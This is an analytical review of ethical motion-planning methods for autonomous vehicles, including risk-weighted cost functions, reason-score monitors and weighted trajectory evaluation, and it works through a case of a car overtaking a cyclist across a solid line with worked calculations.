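Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put several moral principles into one cost function. Their planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates how much risk each one imposes on every road user nearby:

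risk = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability depends on a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. To estimate harm, the researchers fitted a formula to American crash data, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The formula uses the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact, and deliberately excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age.

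Harm depends heavily on how much each party's speed changes in the crash. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 7 metres per second, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 × 7, or 6.6 metres per second, and the car's by only 0.4. A planner that considered only harm to its own passengers would therefore give this collision very little weight.

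The planner takes the highest value of *p* × *H* at any point on a trajectory as that trajectory's risk to a given person. It then combines everyone's risks into one cost:

risk cost = *b* × *B* + *e* × *E* + *m* × *M* − *b* × *R*

The lower-case letters are weights, and the capitals stand for four principles:

- *B* is the average risk to all road users. Reducing it lowers the total risk, whoever bears it.
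- *E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises trajectories that load the risk onto a few people.
- *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. It follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.
- *R* reduces the weight of a person's risk according to their responsibility for it. Someone who breaks a traffic rule bears some responsibility, and motorists always bear a little because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

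Geisslinger and colleagues intend the last term never to give the planner an incentive to endanger a responsible person. The formula in their preprint doesn't guarantee this, because it divides *B* by the number of road users but not *R*. If there are three road users and one is half responsible, the two terms together multiply that person's risk by *b* × (1/3 − 1/2). This factor is negative, so the two terms would reward the planner for increasing the risk. Dividing *R* by the number of road users too would fix the problem.

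The planner then adds the risk cost to the costs of lost mobility and discomfort. A fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, applies before this weighing. The planner may choose a trajectory above this limit only if no trajectory meets all the requirements, and it then considers risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a vehicle behind cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the vehicle stays behind, however much time it would save by passing.

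The cost function has no separate term for the vehicle's own breach of a traffic rule. In the cyclist case, it could compare the cyclist's risk with the passenger's delay, but an engineer would have to add a term for the policymaker's reason.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. The selfish and ethical planners exposed their own vehicle to similar risk, but the ethical one exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The researchers weighted the principles equally and left out responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react.

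In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) repeated the comparison with survey weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. He also tested each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, with harm to each person measured from 0 to 1. "All others" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

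| Planner | Own vehicle | All others | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined ("ethical") | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91 but increased harm to its own passengers by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtraction, rose by 1.07. Most of the extra harm fell on other motorists, who had no say in the trade-off, though they are better protected than cyclists.

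The two principles that sound most protective, equality and minimising the worst harm, did badly on their own. The equality planner was the safest for pedestrians and cyclists but caused more total harm than the selfish planner, since it can make risks more equal by raising some people's risk without lowering anyone else's. The worst-harm planner did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one. It ignores probability, so it may accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a very unlikely severe one.

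The combined planner's results are close to those of the planner that minimised only average risk. Adding the other two principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 and increased total harm by 0.31. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, because collisions were rare. The scenes were also harder than normal traffic, and some collisions happened only because the other road users could not brake or swerve. The figures do support the conclusion that counting other people's risk at all makes a large difference to cyclists, while the exact mixture of principles matters much less.

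Geisslinger found something similar in the trajectories. In most scenes, an observer would hardly notice the difference between the selfish and ethical planners. But in a few, the positions that two principles favoured after two seconds were more than 10 metres apart on average. In those scenes, someone's choice of weights would decide what the vehicle does.

### Does a weighted sum take ethics seriously?

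Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, responded to the work in the journal that had published it and cited a dispute from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed that doctors balance several principles, such as doing good and respecting patients' choices. Bernard Gert and his colleagues objected that such a list gives no guidance when the principles conflict, unless a theory explains how they fit together.

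A similar objection applies to the cost function. Minimising total risk, equalising risk and protecting the worst-off come from rival accounts of fairness, and none of those accounts suggests weighting them at 53, 12 and 35%. Equal weights are no more neutral, because the terms have different scales. Suppose a collision has a probability of one in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5. The risk is 0.0005, but the worst-harm term is 0.5, which is 1,000 times as large. The engineer can shrink that term by raising it to a higher power, but the choice of power then matters as much as the choice of weight.

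Geisslinger and colleagues had argued that no single principle is enough for ethical choices about risk, and that society should agree on the weights. In the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from a survey. Kirchmair and Paulo also want a public decision, at least about whom a vehicle should save in a dilemma, according to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of their later book. So both sides accept that engineers shouldn't make these choices alone. But a survey records what people prefer, and a person can prefer a mixture of principles without a reason.

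Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, reject the idea that a vehicle reasons morally. Software calculates with numbers whose meaning only people understand, so the moral judgement lies with whoever designs the calculation. They propose treating each road user as having a claim on how the vehicle behaves, and giving the vehicle rules for cases in which it can't satisfy every claim. They argue that in ordinary driving it can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety, for example by slowing down near cyclists. If so, a formula for distributing unavoidable harm is of little use in the cyclist case, because the vehicle can keep everyone reasonably safe by waiting. The hard question is how much delay justifies breaking the law.

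TUM (2023), the Munich university where Geisslinger did the research, announced that the team had validated the planner only in simulation and would next try it in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### When one weight changes the manoeuvre

A small example shows how much can depend on a weight. Suppose a planner calculates the cost of each manoeuvre as

cost = 10 × risk + *w* × seconds across the line + seconds of delay

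The weight *w* represents the importance of obeying the solid line. In this invented example, staying behind the cyclist carries 2 units of risk, crossing the line carries 3 and takes four seconds, and squeezing past carries 12. Staying behind causes a delay of 60 seconds if the next legal passing place is 840 metres ahead, and 150 seconds if it is 2,100 metres ahead.

| Delay if the vehicle stays behind | *w* | Cost of staying behind | Cost of crossing | Cost of squeezing past | Choice |
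|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 10 | 80 | 70 | 120 | Cross |
| 60 s | 15 | 80 | 90 | 120 | Stay behind |
| 150 s | 10 | 170 | 70 | 120 | Cross |
| 150 s | 30 | 170 | 150 | 120 | Squeeze past |

With a delay of 60 seconds, the choice changes when *w* reaches 12.5, because 30 + 4 × 12.5 = 80. Whether the vehicle breaks the law can therefore depend on whether *w* is 12 or 13, and no observer could tell from the road which weight was right. Any method that can reach either decision has to switch between them at some point, so this problem isn't peculiar to weights. But *w* is harder for a regulator to discuss than the two-minute limit in the ranked version, because it can't be interpreted without knowing the other weights and the units of everything in the sum.

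The last row is more worrying. An engineer who wants the vehicle to respect the law more might raise *w* from 10 to 30. On the road with the longer delay, the vehicle then no longer crosses the line, but squeezes past the cyclist instead. By the change-one-reason test, the planner has responded correctly to the law, because its new option serves the law better, but that option leaves the cyclist worse off.

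A maximum acceptable risk of 5 units would prevent this. Squeezing past would be ineligible whatever the value of *w*, and the planner would choose between staying behind and crossing. Such a limit makes a cost function much safer because it protects the cyclist when weights unrelated to cyclists change. The result combines a hard constraint with weighing, much as the guidelines from the interview study implied.

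The example also depends on the motion planner receiving the full delay. If the planner counts only the 1.5 seconds it can foresee, staying behind has a cost of 21.5, the lowest in every row. An engineer who noticed that the vehicle never overtook might then lower *w*, even though the fault was in the connection between the layers.

### Must breaking a rule be an explicit decision?

Nolte and colleagues object to leaving such choices to the motion planner. They consider a road with a solid centre line and a parked vehicle in the way, where the planner must either stop or cross the line. In their view, a vehicle should break a traffic rule only through "an explicit decision", and never just because an optimisation happened to produce that result. A planner with only a destination and a cost function may cross the line simply because that trajectory has the lowest cost, without the tactical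 level detecting that the vehicle is about to break a rule.

In ordinary driving too, if the planner's goal is a point well ahead of a slower vehicle on a three-lane road, the cost function determines whether the automated vehicle follows or overtakes, and on which side it passes. Passing on the right is illegal in Germany but allowed in the United States, so the wrong weights could make the vehicle break German law unintentionally. Nolte and colleagues would have the tactical level choose a goal behind the slower vehicle for following, or in the left lane ahead of it for overtaking, and set the motion planner's constraints and weights to match. After an accident, investigators could then explain the vehicle's behaviour as a decision to overtake, which the public can understand more easily than a minimum of a cost function.

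They demonstrated the motion planner in simulation, with a parked object that could be hiding a pedestrian. When they imposed no constraint at the broken centre line, the vehicle moved out of its lane to keep clear of the hidden area. When they made a solid line a hard constraint, the vehicle moved as far left as it could within its lane and passed closer to the hidden area. The researchers chose these settings themselves and did not show how a tactical level would decide between them.

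A cost-based planner could supply that missing step if it worked in two stages. The tactical level would first find the best manoeuvre that obeys every rule, and then the best one that crosses the line. In the first row of the table, these cost 80 and 70. If the saving was large enough, the tactical level would allow the motion planner to cross on this stretch of road. Otherwise, the line would remain a hard constraint. The vehicle would also store the comparison: crossing saved 60 seconds of delay, added risk with a cost of 10, and incurred a penalty of 40 for breaking the rule.

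This would answer the part of the objection about traceability. The tactical level would classify the manoeuvre as illegal before the vehicle began it, and an investigator could see which considerations had justified it. Xiao and colleagues' controller already works in stages, although it relaxes a rule only when it can't find a plan that obeys all of them. A single optimisation over steering and speed would not answer the objection, because it doesn't classify trajectories as lawful or unlawful, and someone would have to inspect the result to identify a violation.

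The two-stage planner only moves the optimisation up a level, since it still decides by comparing costs. But any automatic decision comes from some calculation, including one that follows an explicit rule. If Nolte and colleagues want a person to have decided that a delay of this size justifies crossing, no architecture can meet that demand by itself. People would have to approve the penalty and the required saving in advance, knowing which violations those values would permit.

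The required saving also helps stop the planner from switching back and forth between manoeuvres. With *w* at 10, crossing has a lower penalty than staying behind once the expected delay exceeds 50 seconds. If the estimate varies between 45 and 55 seconds, a planner that always takes the option with the lower penalty could pull out, drop back and pull out again. Requiring a saving of at least 20 would make it stay behind until the expected delay reached 70 seconds.

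Permission also has to be easy to withdraw. If the tactical level updates once a second, and the vehicle and an oncoming car are each travelling at 14 metres per second, they get 28 metres closer between updates. The motion planner, which updates more often, must be able to abandon the manoeuvre and return behind the cyclist without waiting for a new tactical decision. Calvert and Mecacci's simulated vehicle could not do this, and it kept going when the cyclist swerved.

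## Can a monitor of people's reasons tell the planner when to replan?

A planner that compares a lawful manoeuvre with an unlawful one at every update does a lot of work that ordinary driving doesn't require. The vehicle could instead keep its current plan and look for another only when that plan starts to neglect somebody. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, designed a monitor to do this and tested it in a simulation of the cyclist case.

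They added the monitor to a planner that Rahmani, Neumann and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Bi-Level Real-Time Microsimulation Framework for Modeling Two-Dimensional Vehicular Maneuvers at Intersections*. That planner replans if the vehicle strays far from its planned path. A later version, presented in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem, 2025), also replans when it detects a new obstacle. A vehicle can follow a cyclist along its planned path for any length of time without either event occurring. With the monitor, the planner also replans when the vehicle's behaviour leaves someone's reason poorly satisfied.

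### Finding a path and following it

The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to build paths from motion primitives, which are short movements that the vehicle can physically perform, such as a gentle curve to the left. For each unfinished path, the algorithm adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and it extends the path with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the algorithm finds the lowest-cost path that the primitives allow. Straight-line distance is a suitable estimate when cost means length, because no path can be shorter.

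Rahmani and colleagues cut the search time from several seconds to about a hundredth of a second by not extending any path that hit an obstacle, entered an area prohibited by traffic rules, or strayed too far from the goal. That made the traffic rules a hard constraint. Suryana and colleagues used a cost instead:

path cost = *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × roughness + *w*₃ × closeness to obstacles + *w*₄ × use of forbidden areas

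Normally *w*₄ is so large that the search avoids forbidden areas much as it avoids obstacles.

The path then goes to a controller that uses model predictive control. At every time step, the controller predicts how the vehicle would move over a short period under different steering and acceleration commands. It finds the sequence of commands with the lowest total penalty, applies the first, and repeats the calculation from the vehicle's new position. The penalty increases with the squared distance from the path, with errors in speed and heading, and with large or abrupt commands.

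To make these predictions quickly, the controller treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In the 2023 version, the car's heading changes at a rate of (*v*/*L*) × tan δ, where *v* is the speed, *L* is the distance between the two wheels and δ is the steering angle. At 7 metres per second, with the wheels 2.8 metres apart, a steering angle of two degrees turns the car about five degrees each second.

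The controller also predicts where nearby road users will be and brakes to avoid hitting them. If the path runs straight along the lane and a cyclist is in the way, the vehicle slows down and follows the cyclist. It doesn't overtake, because the path search hasn't produced a path through the opposite lane.

### The reason scores

At every time step, the monitor calculates a reason score between 0 and 1 for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. The driver is the person in the vehicle, whose reason is to arrive quickly, and corresponds to the passenger in the cyclist case. In the table, *c* is how many metres the vehicle is over the centre line, and *g* is its distance from the cyclist. *t*₈ and *t*₁₂ are the total times the vehicle has spent within 8 and 12 metres of the cyclist, respectively.

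| Score | Equals 1 if | Otherwise | Falls to 0.7 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The vehicle is on its own side | e^(−0.2*c*) | 1.78 m over the line |
| Cyclist's safety | *g* is over 8 m | e^(−0.2(8 − *g*)) | *g* = 6.22 m |
| Cyclist's comfort | *g* is over 8 m or *t*₈ is under 5 s | e^(−0.2(*t*₈ − 5)) | *t*₈ = 6.78 s |
| Driver | *g* is over 12 m or *t*₁₂ is under 10 s | e^(−0.2(*t*₁₂ − 10)) | *t*₁₂ = 11.78 s |

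The cyclist's overall score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score. If any of the three stakeholders' overall scores falls below 0.7, the planner searches for a new path. The last column comes from solving e^(−0.2*x*) = 0.7, which gives *x* = 0.357/0.2, or about 1.78. Each score therefore reaches the threshold about 1.78 metres or seconds past its limit.

The table corrects an apparent sign error in the formula for the cyclist's safety. The preprint has 1/e^(0.2(*g* − 8)), which increases as the vehicle gets closer and gives 3.67 at a distance of 1.5 metres, although the maximum score is supposed to be 1. Suryana's 2026 dissertation, which includes a chapter based on the published conference paper, has the same formula. In the simulation, however, scores fell when the vehicle came close to the cyclist, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the software.

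Suryana and colleagues based the limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. They chose exponential curves because these are simple and because the researchers expect people's acceptance to drop rapidly once a limit is crossed. To support this expectation, they cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But that finding is about probabilities, not metres or seconds, and it doesn't imply an exponential curve. With a constant of 0.2, a score also takes about 3.5 metres or seconds to halve, which isn't especially rapid. The researchers present the equations as a model that others can adjust.

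### What happened in the simulation

The simulated vehicle approached a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road where the rules prohibited using the opposite lane. Without the monitor, it stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing as it got close and speeding up as the distance grew. It reached its goal after 35 seconds. The driver's score started to fall after about 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end. The cyclist's score fluctuated but declined overall, and the policymaker's stayed at 1.

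With the monitor, the vehicle also began by following the cyclist. After 11.5 seconds, the driver's score fell below 0.7 and the planner searched again. It found a path that briefly used the opposite lane. The vehicle arrived after 18 seconds, 17 seconds sooner than without the monitor. The scores dipped during the manoeuvre but all returned to 1 afterwards.

The reported time doesn't quite fit the formula. Even if the vehicle had been within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start, the driver's score after 11.5 seconds would have been e^(−0.3), or 0.74, and would not have fallen below 0.7 until 11.78 seconds. The difference is too small to affect the result, but it suggests that the software used slightly different settings or measured the time differently.

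How the planner replans matters more. Suryana and colleagues explain that the planner can temporarily lower the penalty for entering forbidden areas, so that its search considers paths through them. As an invented example, suppose the planner adds each path's length in metres to its penalties and picks the path with the lowest total. One path stays in the lane and is 100 metres long, with an obstacle penalty of 50 because the cyclist is in the way. Another is 102 metres long, 30 of them in the opposite lane, which is a forbidden area. With a penalty weight of 10 per metre in that lane, the second path totals 402, compared with 150 for the first, and the vehicle stays in its lane. If the weight drops to 1, the second path totals 132 and the vehicle overtakes. The choice changes at a weight of 1.6. Suryana and colleagues do not give the weights they used.

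The time saved is weak evidence that monitoring reasons helps, because the vehicle without the monitor was never allowed to use the opposite lane. A timer that lowered the weight after 11.5 seconds would have produced the same manoeuvre, and a planner with a low weight from the start might have overtaken sooner. The simulation shows that the monitor can trigger a new search and that the vehicle can follow the resulting path. Showing that monitoring reasons leads to better choices would require comparing it with these simpler alternatives in varied situations.

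The simulation covered only one scenario, with no oncoming traffic. None of the scores depends on whether another vehicle is coming, so the monitor would have triggered replanning at the same moment if a truck had been approaching. The path search and the controller would then have had to keep the vehicle from pulling out or bring it back in time, and the simulation did not test whether they could.

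### What the scores reward

The formulas also give some strange results outside the simulated scene. The next table applies them to five situations on the road from the cyclist case, with lanes 3 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide. In the table, *c* is measured from the centre of the car, and the passing car is assumed to have spent less than 5 seconds within 8 metres of the cyclist.

| Situation | Policymaker | Cyclist | Driver |
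|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 10 m for 12 s | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Following at 7 m for 12 s | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Following at 13 m for 20 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passing at 1.5 m after 13 s within 12 m | 1 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Driving in the middle of the opposite lane, 13 m past the cyclist | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

The policymaker's score almost never triggers replanning. A car in the middle of the opposite lane is 1.5 metres over the line by this measure, so it scores 0.74. Even if the lanes were 3.5 metres wide, it would be 1.75 metres over and score 0.70, just above the threshold. The score also doesn't depend on how long the car stays there, so a car could drive on the wrong side for the rest of the trip without this score triggering a new plan.

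The cyclist's score has the opposite problem. A car that passes 1.5 metres away, which many would consider a careful overtake, scores only 0.27. To score 0.7, it would have to stay 6.22 metres away, more than the width of the road. The plan that the monitor prompted in the simulation would therefore score below the framework's own threshold for the cyclist, unless the vehicle passed much farther away than the road seems to allow.

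This happens because the formula uses one distance for two situations. Eight metres might be a reasonable limit for a car behind a cyclist, but not for a car alongside. An engineer could add a separate limit of 1.5 metres for the sideways gap, but if the constant stayed at 0.2, a car that touched the cyclist would still score 0.74. The constant would have to be larger too; at 2, for example, the score would fall to 0.7 when the gap was about 1.3 metres.

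The driver's score depends on how close the vehicle is to the cyclist, not on how late it will arrive. If the vehicle stays 13 metres back, the score remains at 1 even if the trip takes 40 minutes instead of 20. Behind a cyclist travelling at 7 metres per second, a two-second gap is 14 metres, so a vehicle that kept this distance would never trigger replanning. A more urgent meeting or a longer queue of drivers behind wouldn't change any of the scores either, so by the change-one-reason test the monitor does not respond to urgency.

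The score can also change abruptly. After 20 seconds close to the cyclist, it is e^(−2), or 0.14, at 11.9 metres and 1 at 12.1 metres. The simulated vehicle kept closing in and dropping back, so a similar vehicle might cross this boundary repeatedly. If the planner restored the high penalty for using the opposite lane each time the score recovered, the vehicle could keep switching between overtaking and following.

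Basing the driver's score on the route software's estimate of the delay would avoid these problems. It would also let the monitor distinguish a long solid line from one that is about to end. At present, once the vehicle has been close behind for 11.78 seconds, the monitor triggers replanning even if the line becomes broken 14 metres ahead.

### A constraint or a trigger?

Suryana and colleagues describe the planning problem in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their formal statement makes the threshold a hard constraint that every stakeholder's score must meet at every time step. In their implementation, a low score only triggers a search for a new path, which does not have to bring every score back above the 0.7 threshold.

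If the thresholds were hard constraints, the vehicle could not overtake on this road, because passing would put the cyclist's score below its threshold. But it could stay 13 metres behind the cyclist for the whole trip with perfect scores for all three stakeholders. Treating the thresholds as triggers lets the vehicle overtake, but only because the planner can ignore a score it was supposed to protect.

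The monitor also keeps running during the manoeuvre. If the car passes the cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres, travelling 7 metres per second faster than the bicycle, it spends about 1.7 seconds within 6.22 metres of the cyclist. A monitor that checks ten times a second would trigger replanning about 17 times in that period. An engineer would need to prevent these triggers from making the car hesitate beside the cyclist, while still allowing it to abandon the manoeuvre if an oncoming car appeared.

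The right response also depends on whose score has fallen. If the vehicle has followed the cyclist too closely, it can drop back, which is legal and solves the problem. If it has been over the centre line for too long, it should return to its own lane. Lowering the cost of forbidden areas would make the vehicle less likely to drop back and could keep it over the centre line for longer. Suryana and colleagues give this adjustment as an example but do not say how the planner should choose among responses. At a minimum, the monitor would need to report which score triggered the search, and engineers would need to specify an appropriate response for each score.

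### How much does 0.7 matter?

A lower threshold delays replanning, and a higher one triggers it more often, which takes more computing. For the driver's score, raising the threshold to 0.9 would trigger replanning after 10.5 seconds and lowering it to 0.5 would do so after 13.5 seconds, so the ten-second limit affects the timing more than the threshold does. For the policymaker's score, the same two thresholds correspond to 0.5 metres over the line, when the car has just started to cross, and 3.5 metres, when it is past the middle of the opposite lane.

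Using 0.7 for everyone doesn't treat the stakeholders equally, because what the threshold means depends on the curves. The monitor only checks whether a score is above or below 0.7, so each trigger could be set directly in metres or seconds, without the curves. The vehicle would start each search at the same time as before, except where the cyclist's safety and comfort scores combine. Continuous scores would be more useful if the planner compared how well different paths satisfied each person.

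Suryana and colleagues suggest basing the thresholds on studies or learning them from data about people. Such evidence could show how long passengers usually wait before they become impatient, but not how long they should have to wait before a vehicle may break the law. In the simulation, a low score for the driver led the vehicle to use the forbidden lane. The stricter guidelines from the interview study would not allow this for the passenger's sake alone, even if the monitor measured impatience accurately.

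### What the monitor can explain

The monitor can detect when a plan neglects a reason, provided someone has included that reason and measured it properly. It also produces a record that people can understand. An investigator could see that the planner began a new search at 11.5 seconds because the driver's score had fallen below 0.7, whereas a record of the trajectory's total cost would show only that the cost had changed.

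But the record explains only why the planner looked for a new path, not why it chose one that used the opposite lane. To explain that choice, the investigator would need the costs of the available paths and the temporary value of *w*₄. Nolte and colleagues wanted breaking a traffic rule to be an explicit decision, but here the decision to use the opposite lane still comes from an optimisation, even though the decision to replan is explicit.

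Suryana and colleagues write that "the trigger does not resolve value conflicts" and leave the choice between alternatives to future work. Better measurements would not always settle that choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons can underdetermine a choice, which creates difficulties for both the tracking and tracing conditions. If waiting and overtaking each neglect someone, a monitor can report a low score under either plan, but someone still has to decide which neglect is acceptable.

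The researchers present the monitor as a simpler complement to multi-policy decision-making because it avoids constant replanning, which could save computing power in complicated traffic. The saving may be small with their own planner, though, if a search takes only the hundredth of a second reported for the 2023 version. Ten searches a second would then take about a tenth of the available time, and there might be time to compare several paths before choosing one. Suryana and colleagues also propose using reason scores for that comparison, so that the planner could identify which people a new path would neglect before the vehicle followed it.

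## Can candidate manoeuvres be scored by everyone's reasons at once?

When a monitor detects that a plan has begun to neglect someone, the planner still has to choose a replacement. Suryana and colleagues proposed using reason scores for this choice too. The planner generates several candidate trajectories, and an evaluation module gives each a single score for how well it serves all the stakeholders together. The planner then sends the highest-scoring one to the controller.

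### From moments to a total

The module first scores every moment of a candidate trajectory for each reason, from 0 to 1, with essentially the same formulas as the monitor. (The sign in the formula for the cyclist's safety is correct here, which supports the view that the monitor's version contained a misprint.) It then averages each reason's scores over the whole trajectory:

*F* = (*f*₀ + *f*₁ + … + *f*ₚ) / (*p* + 1)

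Here *f*₀ is the score at the first time step and *f*ₚ the score at the last.

A stakeholder may have several reasons, so the module combines them with weights that add up to 1. If a cyclist's safety averaged 0.9 with a weight of 0.7, and comfort averaged 0.5 with a weight of 0.3, the cyclist's score would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. A further set of weights, which also add up to 1, combines the stakeholders:

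total = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the scores of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. The balance function *B* reduces the total when the weights are unequal and makes it zero if any stakeholder has no weight. Suryana and colleagues included it because a system that ignores a relevant person's reasons would fail the tracking condition.

The formula builds on Calvert and Mecacci's idea of tracking as a sum of reasons, but includes the law and lets engineers vary the weights.

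### The closest pass wins

Suryana and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-lane rural road with 3.5-metre lanes and a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. A cyclist was riding ahead of the vehicle at 5 kilometres an hour, overtaking was illegal, and there was no oncoming traffic. The researchers adjusted the path search in their planner to produce four candidate manoeuvres. Three overtook the cyclist, with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stayed behind. A larger gap took the vehicle further into the opposite lane.

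With equal weights, the small-gap pass had the highest total and staying behind had the lowest. The researchers then varied the weights and mapped which manoeuvre scored highest. It was the small-gap pass when the driver's weight was high, the large-gap pass when the cyclist's was, and staying behind when the policymaker's was. They mention no region of the map where the medium-gap pass alone scored highest.

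The later versions keep the same result. In *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on how small changes in the weights can change which candidate wins. Chapter 4 of Suryana's thesis uses the same four candidates and scoring formulas, but states explicitly that the highest total wins. It also allows other ways of combining scores over time, such as a cumulative cost.

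Suryana and colleagues accept that the winning manoeuvre is illegal and conflicts with public expectations of automated vehicles. They argue that the framework is meant to show tensions between people's reasons, not to endorse breaking the law, and they compare the case to a driver who mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. In the thesis, Suryana adds that the experiment used the selection rule only for evaluation and comparison. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but in the proposed architecture the planner would carry out the winning trajectory, so a vehicle using these scores on a road would pass the cyclist with the smallest gap among the candidates.

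### Why the scores favour a small gap

The close pass wins partly because the module averages scores over time, so a brief danger lowers the cyclist's score much less than a long wait lowers the driver's. Suppose a 20-second plan puts the vehicle 1 metre from the cyclist for two seconds and more than 8 metres away for the rest. With the monitor's 8-metre limit, the cyclist's score during those two seconds is e^(−0.2 × 7), or 0.25, and the average is (18 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/20, or about 0.92. Now suppose the vehicle follows the cyclist for 30 seconds and the driver tolerates the first ten. The driver's score then decays for 20 seconds, and its average over the plan is only about 0.50.

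The table applies this to all four candidates, using the monitor's limits and invented movements. The cyclist rides in the middle of the lane. The cyclist is 0.6 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide. Each pass is part of a 20-second plan, with two seconds at the closest distance and four seconds across the line. The vehicle that stays behind follows at 7 metres for 30 seconds.

| Candidate | Policymaker | Cyclist | Driver | Total with equal weights |
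|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with a 1 m gap | 0.983 | 0.925 | 1 | 0.969 |
| Pass with a 2 m gap | 0.950 | 0.930 | 1 | 0.960 |
| Pass with a 3 m gap | 0.923 | 0.937 | 1 | 0.953 |
| Stay behind at 7 m | 1 | 0.272 | 0.497 | 0.590 |

These numbers differ from the published ones, but the same manoeuvres score highest and lowest. In this example, all three passes give the driver the same score, although Suryana and colleagues describe the small-gap pass as prioritising the driver. The small-gap pass scores highest overall because it keeps the car closer to its own lane. Widening the gap from 1 metre to 3 raises the cyclist's score by only 0.012 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.060.

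The cyclist's score rises so little because the monitor's 8-metre limit applies to a car alongside as well as to one behind. A car that touched the cyclist for two seconds would average 0.920, compared with 0.925 for a 1-metre gap, so the reason score barely distinguishes a collision from a near miss. The planner's path search avoids obstacles separately, so it should not propose a trajectory that hits the cyclist.

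Averaging also makes the score depend on the plan's length. If the vehicle spends two seconds 1 metre from the cyclist, the cyclist's average score is 0.70 in a five-second plan and 0.97 in a 60-second one. The pass is the same in both, and the score is higher only because the longer plan includes more empty road.

The result also depends on which candidates the planner proposes. If it also proposed following at 13 metres, which gives all three stakeholders a perfect score, that candidate would beat the other four under any weights that counted all three stakeholders. The experiment therefore compares overtaking with only one way of following, and doesn't show that overtaking serves people's reasons better than following in general.

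### Safety as a condition

Suryana reports that the experts in the interview study treated safety as the primary, "non-negotiable" consideration, rather than as one term in a sum. Experts who supported overtaking did so only if the other lane was clear or the cyclist had enough room. The experts gave the cyclist priority mainly because cyclists are unprotected. One cited Vision Zero, the policy of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road, and another cited the legal principle of protecting vulnerable road users. They thought the passenger's punctuality mattered less, partly because the vehicle protects the passenger.

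A weighted sum cannot represent a condition of this kind. Giving the cyclist more weight raises the gain needed elsewhere to outweigh the cyclist's safety, but it does not forbid that trade.

An engineer could instead require a minimum score, but the result depends heavily on how the planner applies it. Suppose the minimum is 0.7, the monitor's threshold. If it applies to scores averaged over the plan, all three passes in the table meet it and staying behind does not, so the planner would exclude the only lawful candidate and keep the close pass. If it applies at every moment, as in the monitor's formal statement, it excludes all four candidates, because even the widest pass lowers the cyclist's score to 0.37.

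A constraint in metres works better. If the vehicle must leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres, the small-gap pass is ineligible, and the 2-metre pass has the highest total of those that remain. The planner then uses the reasons only to choose between manoeuvres that are safe enough. If the solid line is also a hard constraint, staying behind is the only option and the weights make no difference.

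No set of weights could have produced the choice of the 2-metre pass in this example. It beats the 1-metre pass only if the cyclist's weight is more than 6.1 times the policymaker's, and it beats the 3-metre pass only if the cyclist's weight is less than 4.1 times the policymaker's. These conditions conflict, so as the cyclist's weight rises, a weighted sum switches directly from the smallest gap to the largest. Weighted sums are known to miss some compromises at every setting of the weights, even when no other option is better for everyone. This may also explain why the medium-gap pass did not win in the published results.

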